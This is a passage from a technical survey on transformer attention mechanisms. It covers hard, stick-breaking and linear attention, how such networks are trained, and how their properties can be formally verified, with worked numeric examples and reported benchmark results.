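| T | Weights | Output | Slope in the first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 5.75 | 2.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.00000 | 9.9995 | 0.0045 |

At a high softmax temperature, every token has some influence on the output, so training can compare their effects. The gradient nearly vanishes when the temperature is low, so a head that attends to the wrong token will probably continue to do so.

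Gumbel-softmax adds randomness, so that training also tries tokens that are not in the lead. In each training step it

1. draws a number U between 0 and 1 for each token and adds −ln(−ln U) to that token's score,
2. divides the noisy scores by T, and
3. applies softmax.

In this example, the first token has the highest noisy score 66.5% of the time, which is exactly its softmax weight. As T falls, each sample comes closer to selecting a single token.

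Both methods train a soft network, and the developer then deploys a hard one. A straight-through gradient removes this mismatch from the forward pass. *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) writes it as

weights = detach(hard − soft) + soft,

where "detach" tells the training software to treat the bracket as a constant. The two soft terms cancel in the forward pass, so the network computes with the hard weights, but the gradient comes from the soft ones. *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (2026) describes the same split, for threshold units, as running at temperature zero and training at a higher one.

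The drawback is that the gradient belongs to a different function from the one computed in the forward pass. In the example, the soft slope with respect to the first score is 2.83, but raising that score would leave the hard output at 10. The gradient also depends on where one makes the substitution. *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention* (2026) defines two straight-through rules, one applied before the weights are normalized and one after. They have the same forward pass but generally different gradients.

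A fourth method, stick-breaking attention, suits rightmost hard attention. Each earlier token gets a score between 0 and 1, and its weight is that score multiplied by (1 − score) for every token between it and the current position. For scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, ordered from farthest to nearest, the weights are 0.162, 0.72 and 0.1. If all the scores are 0 or 1, the nearest token with a score of 1 gets all the weight.

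### Accuracy

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained small hard-attention networks with Gumbel-softmax, lowering the temperature from 3 to 0.01. Further restrictions, described below, allow the networks to be converted to Python code. On sequences of up to 8 or 16 tokens, the networks reached more than 99% accuracy on five of seven algorithmic tasks, including sorting, reversing and checking brackets. Accuracy was lowest, at 75.7%, on listing the tokens by frequency.

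They also compared these networks with standard softmax transformers on real text. The table's first row gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the other rows give accuracy. The baselines ignore context or word order.

| Task | Baseline | Softmax transformer | Hard-attention program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people, places and organizations | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Type of question | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
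| Sentiment of film reviews | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topic | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

Three of these tasks hardly test attention, since a simple word count does about as well as either network, so they are weak evidence that hard attention is competitive. On the question-type task, where the softmax transformer improves most on the word count, the hard-attention network scores three points below the softmax transformer.

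The accuracy gap grows quickly with task size. When Friedman and colleagues doubled both the vocabulary and the maximum length of the algorithmic tasks from 8 to 16, accuracy fell for both kinds of network, but the hard-attention networks trailed by more than 50 points in the worst case.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the training is to blame. A two-layer program can reverse any sequence, yet training from random starting weights reached only about 24% accuracy at the larger size. The researchers then set most of the network's choices to the known solution by hand and left the rest to training:

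| Left to training, besides the remaining weights | Accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| Which variables the feed-forward layer reads | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| Matching rule of the first attention head | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
| Variables that the first head reads | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
| Matching rule of the second head | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |
| Variables that the second head reads | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |

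The architecture can express the solution, but a single undecided choice in an attention head is often enough to prevent training from finding it.

More recent work has better results on narrower tasks. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lowered the temperature from 10 to 0.1 and then extracted Python programs from the trained networks. The programs were 100% accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks, such as adding the last two numbers or computing parity. Two others reached 98% and 99%, division by three reached 67%, and a simulation of a magnetic force reached 2%. The paper compared these programs with ones extracted from recurrent networks, so the results do not show how accurate a softmax transformer would have been.

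Zhang and colleagues also tracked the loss of the hard network during training. The soft network learned the task first, and the gap between the soft and hard losses closed somewhat later, as the temperature fell. Soft accuracy can therefore be misleading if training stops early, so it is safer to measure accuracy with the hard selection.

*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) used stick-breaking attention to learn the rules of five planning problems from action sequences. A network whose weights correspond directly to the rules was harder to train and needed more data than a standard transformer. The standard transformer with stick-breaking attention reached near-perfect training accuracy and generalized well, while versions with other attention mechanisms failed on long sequences. The recency rule helped in this task because whether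 an action is possible depends on the last action that changed each relevant fact.

### Verifying a selection over a box of inputs

Suppose that the inputs are continuous, as with pixels or perturbed word vectors, and that a verifier has bounds l_j and u_j on each score in a row. It can proceed as follows:

1. Find the largest lower bound in the row.
2. Discard every token whose upper bound is below it, since that token can never win.
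3. If one token is left, replace the whole row of attention by a copy of that token's value vector.
4. If several are left, give each of them a binary variable.

In the earlier example, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. If each can move by 0.4, the first is at least 1.6 and the others are at most 1.4 and 0.4, so hard attention always selects the first and outputs exactly 10. Softmax attention with the same score ranges can output anything from 3.30 to 7.66. If each score can move by 0.6, the first could be as low as 1.4 and the second as high as 1.6, so hard attention could select either. It can't select the third, which is at most 0.6.

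The test in steps 1 and 2 can fail for the same reason as the test that bounds each logit separately. If a query q lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and two keys are 3 and 2, the scores range from 1.5 to 4.5 and from 1 to 3. These ranges overlap, even though the first score always exceeds the second by q, which is at least 0.5. A verifier should bound the difference q·(k_t − k_j) directly whenever the separate ranges overlap.

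A fixed hard selection simplifies the problem more than a fixed sparsemax support does, because sparsemax with two supported tokens still multiplies varying weights by values. Once the hard selection is fixed, the scores no longer matter, so the verifier can remove them and their query-key products from the program.

Hard attention with fixed selections also limits how far a perturbation spreads. When one token of a 32-token sentence varies, every token of a softmax transformer depends on it after one layer. With fixed hard selections, only that token and the tokens that select it vary. If three others select it, four tokens vary in the second layer, and only 16 of the 1,024 attention scores there are products of a varying query and a varying key.

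For a row with several candidates, let a_j = 1 mean that token j wins, let m be the highest score and let u be the largest upper bound in the row. The selection is then

a_1 + … + a_C = 1,

s_j ≤ m ≤ s_j + (u − l_j)·(1 − a_j) for each of the C candidates.

If a_j = 1, the second line forces s_j = m, so no other score can be higher. If a_j = 0, the right-hand side of that line is at least u, so the line has no effect. The output is the sum of the products a_j·v_j, and the McCormick planes represent each product exactly because a_j is binary.

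All entries of the value vector share one set of binary variables. In the example with movements of 0.6, the values are constants and the output is 10·a_1.

Unlike with confidence properties, a verifier cannot avoid the binary variables by appending ReLU layers. Bollig gives the identity max(x_1, x_2) = ReLU(x_1 − x_2) + x_2, so ReLUs can compute the highest score. But they cannot select the value that belongs to that score, because a ReLU network is continuous and the selected value can jump when a different position takes the highest score.

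This encoding allows any tied token to be selected, so a proof holds whether ties go to the leftmost or the rightmost token. The proof does not cover averaging hard attention, whose output at a tie can lie strictly between the tied tokens' values. In the example, the encoding allows 10 and 0 but not 5. To cover averaging, the solver would also need to consider each possible set of tied tokens, with the average of their values as the output.

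The scores still contain products of queries and keys, so the full program is in general an MIQCP, like the one for sparsemax. If only one token varies and no layer normalization precedes the first attention layer, the only quadratic score in that layer is the token's score against itself. If tokens also cannot attend to themselves, that score disappears and the layer can be encoded exactly as a MILP.

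The jumps are the main disadvantage. When two score ranges overlap, bound propagation has to allow every value between the two candidates' values, here from 0 to 10, however small the overlap. Each such row also multiplies the number of cases, so ten rows with two candidates each have up to 1,024 combinations of winners. No one appears to have published results for this procedure on a trained network with continuous inputs, so it is unknown how many selections would be fixed in practice.

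### How close softmax comes to a hard selection

If the top score leads every other by at least g, each other token's softmax weight is at most exp(−g) times the top token's. All the others together therefore receive at most

(K − 1)·exp(−g).

With 16 tokens and a lead of 8, the bound is 15 × 0.000335 = 0.0050. If the values lie between −10 and 10, the softmax output differs from the selected value by at most 0.0050 × 20 = 0.10. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a similar bound of 2n·exp(−g) for n tokens on the summed difference between all the weights.

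A verifier can use this to check a softmax model without analyzing the softmax itself. If it proves that the top score leads the others by at least 8 over the whole input box, it can replace the row with the winning value plus an unknown error between −0.10 and 0.10. It then carries that error through the later layers like any other uncertainty. The result holds for the softmax model itself, with its own weights.

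The required lead grows slowly with the length of the row. Keeping the other tokens' share below 0.001 requires a lead of 9.6 with 16 tokens and 13.8 with 1,024. A trained model may have much smaller leads. In the example with scores 2, 1 and 0, the lead is 1 and the outputs are 5.75 and 10.

Multiplying the queries by a constant multiplies every lead by the same factor. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) shows that keeping the error to at most ε needs a factor of (ln(K − 1) − ln ε) divided by the original lead. It treats two close scores separately, because no fixed factor is large enough near a tie. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) chooses the factor and the rounding precision so that the softmax model generates the same tokens as the hard-attention model.

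*The Transformer Cookbook* points out that in floating-point arithmetic, softmax exactly equals averaging hard attention once the exponentials of all tokens scoring below the maximum round to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the maximum must exceed the other scores by about 104, as with logits at the output.

### Transformer Programs

Discrete tokens can also make the products in the scores unnecessary. Friedman and colleagues trained networks called Transformer Programs, in which every variable takes one of k values. Each attention head uses one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value. A learned table assigns one matching key value to each query value, and the head attends to the nearest token with that key, or to the first token if none has it. The feed-forward layers are lookup tables with two inputs. Some heads instead count the matching tokens, which gives whole numbers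 within a known range.

The query-key product is then a table lookup, so the network can be converted mechanically into a Python program that computes the same function. In a two-layer example, the first head copies the previous token. The second looks for a position whose previous token was the current letter, to find the number that followed that letter last time. The best programs for the algorithmic tasks had between 324 and 9,975 lines, which simple pruning cut to between 160 and 892.

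Friedman and colleagues examined these programs with a debugger but did not prove properties of them. A computer could prove properties of the sorting program by testing it on every sequence of eight tokens from a vocabulary of eight, since there are only 8⁸, or about 16.8 million. With 16 tokens and 16 symbols there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ sequences, which is too many to test, so a solver would have to search them. The program can be encoded for the solver without approximation because every step is a table lookup, a comparison or a whole-number sum. The encoding is also exact when the inputs to check are those an attacker can make by swapping each word for one of a few synonyms.

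The programs that Zhang and colleagues produce are shorter but less useful for verification. They identify attention patterns statistically, for example by checking whether a head puts most of its weight on the previous token, and fit formulas to the feed-forward layers' outputs on validation data. The resulting program only approximates the network, so a proof about the program does not guarantee anything about the network.

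### Checking counting programs for inputs of any length

Jiang and colleagues built their verified programs by local search rather than by training a network. The search uses 1,000 labelled words of up to 100 letters, changes one rule at a time, and sometimes accepts a worse program to avoid getting stuck. The rules count tokens, which is closer to softmax attention with equal weights than to hard selection. For balanced brackets, for example, the program counts opening and closing brackets and records a violation whenever the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. It accepts the word if there was no violation and the totals are equal.

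To verify a program, the tool translates each count into a running total in Lustre, a language for embedded systems. The model checker Kind 2 then uses SMT solvers, which decide logical formulas containing arithmetic, to check one of three properties for words of every length:

- the program accepts the same words as another program,
- it accepts only words that the other accepts, or
- it accepts every word.

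In one application, the tool looks for a smaller program equivalent to a given one. Whenever Kind 2 finds a word on which the two disagree, the search adds it to the examples and continues. Some of the times, in seconds, were:

| Language | Rounds | Search | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "ab" | 6 | 2.2 | 12.5 |
| Majority | 9 | 4.8 | 19.9 |
| Balanced brackets | 21 | 27.7 | 41.7 |
| Equal blocks of a, b and c | 22 | 88.7 | 42.4 |
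| Each letter is the most frequent successor so far | 27 | 153.5 | 46.9 |

The programs printed in the paper have between 2 and 20 rules. The tool succeeded on 15 of 18 languages within the 300-second limit. In a second application, where the program had to fit labelled examples and accept only words allowed by a partial specification, the tool succeeded on 11. Some failures are unavoidable, since no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it accepts at least one word.

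An equivalence proof also doesn't show that the specification is correct. The paper describes one language as the words with at least one a, but the program printed for it tests for a b. Kind 2 would prove another program equivalent to this one without revealing the mistake.

### Star-free languages

Theory describes precisely which languages a hard-attention network can recognize, where a language is a set of words. A language is star-free if it can be built from single letters using "or", concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition. The words ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language, because they are exactly the words over the letters a and b that start with a, end with b, and contain neither aa nor bb. The words of even length over the single letter a do not form a star-free language, because recognizing them requires counting modulo two.

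In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) prove the claim in the title for transformers that have no position information, whose attention selects one token, and in which each token can attend only to earlier tokens or only to later ones, never to itself. The star-free languages are also the languages definable in linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard specification language for hardware and software.

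This lets a verifier reject some specifications without testing a network. For example, no such transformer accepts exactly the words of even length. The verifier can also translate the network into an LTL formula, add the negation of the property, for instance "every b comes directly after an a", and use an existing solver to check whether any word satisfies both. If none does, the property holds for all lengths.

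The size of the formula is the obstacle. Bergsträßer and colleagues reduced it from doubly to singly exponential, but that is still too large to be practical for all but tiny networks. They leave to others the challenge of applying practical verification techniques to such models.

The rule for breaking ties affects both what a network can do and how hard it is to check. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) show in *Unique Hard Attention* that, among models that look only at earlier tokens, one that picks the leftmost of the tied tokens is strictly weaker than one that picks the rightmost. For example, the leftmost model cannot always read the token just before the current one, which the rightmost model does easily. But checking whether a leftmost model accepts any word is in NEXPTIME, while the same problem for a rightmost model is EXPSPACE-complete. The leftmost model also recognizes the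 same languages as softmax attention with a fixed number of bits, which makes it the better theoretical stand-in for real transformers.

### From small formal tasks to larger models

These results concern which strings a network accepts. They transfer poorly to the robustness of an image classifier, where the inputs are continuous and the verifier must again handle score products. Even for text, the exact methods rely on small tables. A head in a Transformer Program with 64 values per variable needs only a 64-by-64 table, but the text classifiers had to compress a vocabulary of 10,000 words into a few such variables.

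Selecting one token at a time also restricts what a shallow network can compute. Zhang and colleagues warn that combining information from many positions may require more layers as the input gets longer. Attention heads that count, such as those in Transformer Programs, avoid needing the extra layers for totals but not for every kind of average.

The planning experiments are more encouraging. Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained a transformer on short sequences and extracted rules that also worked on long ones, where standard transformers without stick-breaking attention failed. Existing planning software could use the rules directly. This worked because the task has exact rules to find. For ordinary language, nobody can write down the program that training should recover, and the models trained here are far smaller than the billion-parameter entmax models. Sparsemax is a more practical starting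 point for larger networks because it has usable gradients and can still select a single token.

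## Linear and kernelized attention

Sparsemax, ReLU and hard attention all compute a score for every pair of tokens. Linear attention avoids this by rearranging the computation, which makes it fast on long texts. It also drops the exponential of the scores, so it, too, may be easier to verify.

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, start from a general form of attention. Token j's weight is a nonnegative similarity between the query and its key, divided by the sum of the similarities in the row. Softmax attention uses the exponential of the score. Linear attention uses φ(q)·φ(k_j), where the feature map φ turns each query or key into a new vector. (Mathematicians call such a similarity a kernel, hence "kernelized attention".) The output is

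o = (φ(q)·φ(k_1) v_1 + … + φ(q)·φ(k_K) v_K) / (φ(q)·φ(k_1) + … + φ(q)·φ(k_K)).

Every term contains φ(q), so the layer can take it out of both sums:

S = φ(k_1)v_1ᵀ + … + φ(k_K)v_Kᵀ

z = φ(k_1) + … + φ(k_K)

o = φ(q)ᵀS / (φ(q)·z).

The layer computes S and z once and reuses them for every query, so the amount of computation grows with K instead of K². Suppose φ(q) = (1, 2) and three tokens have the transformed keys (3, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1) and the values 10, 0 and −10. The similarities are 5, 3 and 2, and the output is (50 − 20)/10 = 3. Computing S = (30, 0) and z = (4, 3) first, then taking their dot products with φ(q), gives the same output, 30/10 = 3.

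When a model generates text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so S and z are running totals. The layer then works like a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size.

### The original feature maps

No finite feature map reproduces the exponential exactly. Katharopoulos and colleagues used elu+1, which acts on each entry and equals x + 1 for x ≥ 0 and exp(x) for x < 0. They preferred it to ReLU because ReLU has no gradient for negative inputs. Lower is better on all three of their tests:

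| Test | Softmax | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Generating digits, bits per dimension | 0.621 | 0.644 |
| Generating CIFAR-10 images, bits per dimension | 3.47 | 3.40 |
| Speech recognition, phoneme error rate | 5.12% | 8.08% |

In the CIFAR-10 comparison, both models trained for one week on one GPU, and the linear model completed three times as many passes through the data.

*Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2020) approximates softmax attention itself. With the division by √d absorbed into q and k, it relies on the identity

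exp(q·k) = the average of exp(ω·q − |q|²/2) · exp(ω·k − |k|²/2)

over random vectors ω whose entries follow a standard normal distribution. Drawing m such vectors gives a feature map with m entries. *Data-Aware Random Feature Kernel for Transformers* (2026) describes the result as an unbiased estimate of the exponential, but single draws can be far off. For m independent vectors, the standard error relative to the true value is

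√((exp(|q + k|²) − 1)/m).

With 256 random features, the standard error in estimating exp(q·k) is 8% of the true value when |q + k| = 1, but about 186 times the true value when |q + k| = 4. Performers reduce the error by choosing orthogonal random vectors, but *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) warns that random features still blur sharply peaked attention.

### Recall and the delta rule

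The fixed size of a linear attention layer's memory limits how much the layer can look up later. With the identity as feature map and no denominator, a query equal to k_i returns exactly v_i only if k_i has norm one and is orthogonal to every other key. With 64-dimensional keys, at most 64 tokens can satisfy this.

Plain linear attention also never erases anything. If it stores 10 under a key of length one and later 4 under the same key, the lookup returns 14. The delta rule corrects this by retrieving the old value first and adding only the difference. Gated DeltaNet combines it with a gate that shrinks the whole memory at each step, and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each entry of the key its own decay. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) writes the KDA update of a memory W as

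W_new = W D + β·(v − W D κ)κᵀ,

where D is a diagonal matrix of decay factors, κ the transformed key and β the strength of the correction.

Pure linear models still lag behind softmax attention on recall. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), they scored between about 0.1 and 0.35 on RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts, while full softmax attention scored about 0.42. Most designs approached or exceeded that score with one softmax layer for every three linear ones. The ratio of linear to softmax layers made little difference to ordinary language modelling.

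### Hybrids in large models

The strongest published case for hybrids comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*. They trained a model with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token, and used the same training recipe for the alternatives. The scores after 1.4 trillion training tokens, as *Kimi Linear* reports them, were:

| Model | MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | RULER at 128,000 tokens |
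|---|---|---|
| Full softmax attention | 47.2 | 81.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 47.9 | 80.5 |
| KDA hybrid | 51.0 | 84.3 |

Moonshot AI, which did this work, has since scaled the design to 2.8 trillion parameters. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 KDA layers and 24 softmax layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3.1 Pro, the November 2026 version of the model, keeps the 69 linear layers but lets each query in the other 24 attend to at most 2,048 selected positions. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 also has about three linear layers for each softmax layer, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*. These models are evidence that such designs are being adopted, but they don't provide a controlled comparison.

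MiniMax, by contrast, chose full attention for M2. Writing for the pre-training team in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun reports that MiniMax's hybrids had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but showed clear deficits in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. The team then tuned a hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on a proxy measure, but did not know whether this would hold at a still larger scale. MiniMax tested a different linear mechanism, so its experience does not contradict the Kimi results, but it does suggest caution about benchmark parity in small models.

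A verifier for a hybrid model faces the difficulties of both kinds of layer. It still needs softmax bounds for a quarter of Kimi K3's layers. In K3.1 Pro, it would also have to handle position selection, where a small input change can swap one token for another, as in hard attention.

### The same function in a different order

Reordering changes how fast the model runs, but over the real numbers the function stays the same. Any property that holds for one order holds for the other. The number of products does change. If all queries, keys and values vary and have length 64, a head without a denominator needs:

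| Tokens | Products, scores first | Products, key-value sum first |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,072 | 262,144 |
| 64 | 524,288 | 524,288 |
| 1,024 | 134,217,728 | 8,388,608 |

A verifier has to enclose each of these products, for example between McCormick planes. Reordering therefore helps with long inputs, but it doubles the work for the 32-token sentence from earlier.

With the identity as feature map and no denominator, each output is a cubic polynomial in the layer's input. Take two tokens with keys (c, d) and (e, f) and single-number values v and w. For a query (a, b), the output is

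o = acv + bdv + aew + bfw.

The two orders group these four terms differently:

- scores first: (ac + bd)·v + (ae + bf)·w
- key-value sum first: a·(cv + ew) + b·(dv + fw)

Interval bounds depend on how the products are grouped. Suppose the query is (1, 1) and the keys (1, −0.8) and (1, 1) have values v and w, where w is 1 and v varies from −1 to 1. Computing the scores first gives an output of 0.2v + 2, which lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Computing the key-value sum first gives a vector with entries v + 1 and 1 − 0.8v. Interval arithmetic bounds each entry separately, ignoring that both depend on the same v, so the bounds on their total widen to 0.2 and 3.8.

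The loss can also go the other way. Let the query be (a, 1) with a between 0 and 2, both keys (1, 1), and the values 1 and −0.8. The key-value sum is then exactly (0.2, 0.2), while the scores-first order treats two equal scores as if they could differ:

| What varies | True output | Scores first | Key-value sum first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value v | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.2 to 3.8 |
| The query entry a | 0.2 to 0.6 | −1.4 to 2.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

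Both orders are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter of the lower and upper bounds. A tool that follows the network file uses whichever order the developer exported. Linear bounds would be exact in both rows because only one quantity varies. When queries, keys and values all vary, a verifier has to relax products in either order.

The delta rule makes the polynomial's degree grow with the number of tokens. Even with a constant β, no decay and transformed keys that are linear in the input, each new token multiplies the old memory by two more factors of the input. The output after K tokens has degree 2K + 1, or 65 for 32 tokens, whereas plain linear attention stays cubic at any length. In practice, the decay and β usually depend on the input, which adds further products.

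### Feature maps and the denominator

Most of the choices that make linear attention behave well in training bring back something that the verifier wanted to remove:

| Feature map | Piecewise linear? | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | yes | can be zero or negative |
| ReLU | yes | can be zero |
| elu+1 | no, exponential below zero | always positive |
| Random exponential features | no | always positive |

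ReLU is the feature map φ best suited to an exact encoding. A solver that accepts products of variables can encode the division as o·(φ(q)·z) = φ(q)ᵀS. The ReLUs act on entries of the queries and keys, which are easier to bound than attention scores because they are affine functions of the layer's input. However, there may be more ReLUs to encode than in ReLU attention, which applies them to the scores. A head with 32 tokens and query and key vectors of length 64 has 4,096 query and key entries but 1,024 scores.

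If every entry of φ(q) is zero, the layer divides zero by zero. Developers can avoid this with strictly positive features or a small floor. *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) uses such floors for several feature maps. A floor keeps the function well defined, but it may not give useful bounds. If the verifier's only lower bound on the denominator is a floor of 0.000001, its upper bound on the reciprocal is one million.

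With elu+1, the denominator is always positive but can be very small. For example, if two tokens have values 4 and 6 and single-entry keys between −5 and 0, each φ(k) lies between 0.0067 and 1. The query's feature cancels, so the numerator lies between 0.067 and 10 and the denominator between 0.013 and 2. Dividing these ranges gives an output between 0.03 and 742, but the true range is 4.01 to 5.99.

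The verifier can fix this by using the individual attention weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one, so the output must lie between 4 and 6. The argument behind Vertex-Softmax also applies, because it holds for any positive terms that vary independently, not only exponentials. Given a positive range for each φ(q)·φ(k_j), the same sorting algorithm finds the exact minimum of a weighted sum of the attention weights. But this requires one term per pair of tokens, so the verifier loses the efficiency gained from the reordering.

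Performer features are the least convenient to verify. A head with 32 tokens and 256 features needs 16,384 exponentials, compared with 1,024 for softmax, and each exponent contains a square. As with the other replacements, a proof about the Performer does not carry over to the softmax model, which the Performer matches only on average over the random draws of its features.

### Results from verifiers

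Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested five verifiers on normalized linear attention in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. They built the networks by hand so that they could prove robustness separately. In every row of the attention matrix, one key's similarity is at least ρ times the sum of the others throughout the perturbation box, so its weight is at least ρ/(1 + ρ), or 0.9 for ρ = 9. The attention output for each row therefore stays near one value vector, and the rest of the network is too insensitive for the remaining movement to change the class.

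The table gives the number of instances proved and the average time, which counts a timeout as the full limit:

| Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 with linear attention | 18 (96 s) | 18 (70 s) | not supported |
| 17 with softmax attention | 17 (138 s) | 17 (140 s) | 17 (6 s) |
| 22 polynomial networks | 16 (111 s) | 11 (140 s) | 0 |

Marabou and nnenum solved none of these. The times do not show that linear attention is easier to verify, because the linear-attention instances have only two to six tokens, while the softmax ones have up to 32. The clearest difference is that PyRAT could handle the softmax networks but not the linear ones. None of the attention networks was trained.

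The polynomial networks suggest roughly how the degree affects the difficulty of verification. Each has one hidden layer that raises affine functions of the input to a fixed power. In one series with 100 inputs, α,β-CROWN proved all instances up to degree 16 in about eight seconds each, but only two of five at degree 22. Three consecutive cubic attention layers already have degree 27. They also multiply different quantities together, and such products are harder to bound than powers of a single quantity.

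### Bounds for recurrent models

The recurrent form lets a verifier process a text token by token, keeping only bounds on the memory. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024) connects linear attention to state-space models such as Mamba, which also have a fixed-size memory. Results about those models are therefore relevant here.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies layers that multiply each memory entry by a decay factor and add a new term. If the factors are nonnegative, as in Mamba, propagating intervals from one step to the next adds no looseness beyond that already in the bounds on the factors and the new terms. If each token adds an uncertainty of 0.01 and the decay factor is exactly 0.9, an entry's total uncertainty never exceeds 0.1, however long the text. Plain linear attention has a factor of one, so the uncertainty reaches 10 after 1,000 tokens,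 although the denominator grows as well.

Interval bounds do much worse if the update mixes memory entries with different signs, as the delta rule does. Consider an example with β = 1, no decay and a known unit-length key with 64 equal entries, where every memory entry starts with the same uncertainty. The true range of each memory entry widens by a factor of 1.97 at the first token and then stays the same if the key repeats. Interval bounds widen by that factor at every token, so after ten tokens they are 875 times as wide as at the start. Linear bounds avoid the problem in this example because the keys are constant.

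Xie and Alanwar also derive certificates that hold however many times a perturbed passage is repeated before a document. They trained small models on one task with this certificate as part of the objective. Models based on minGRU, a simplified recurrent network, had clean accuracy above 80% in every run, while two of three Mamba runs fell below 78%. Allowing unlimited context lowered the minGRU models' certified accuracy by only a few points. These models retained no detectable trace of a document 4,096 tokens later, so part of their robustness may come from forgetting.

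Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, prove a bound on how far a small input change can move the hidden state of a Mamba-type cell. The bound holds at every sequence length and, for small changes, is within a factor of about two of the best possible. To certify a classification, a verifier would still have to propagate that bound through the rest of the network.

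*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that when input length is unlimited, no algorithm can decide in general whether a state-space model accepts some input. The same is true of transformers.

Rounding may also matter more in linear attention than in softmax attention. Sun reports that linear attention is currently far more sensitive to numerical precision than full attention, especially when the memory is stored with few bits. Xie and Alanwar's certificates hold for the network in real arithmetic, not for a deployed 32-bit version. A proof for a deployed network that stores the memory at low precision would have to include the rounding error of every update.
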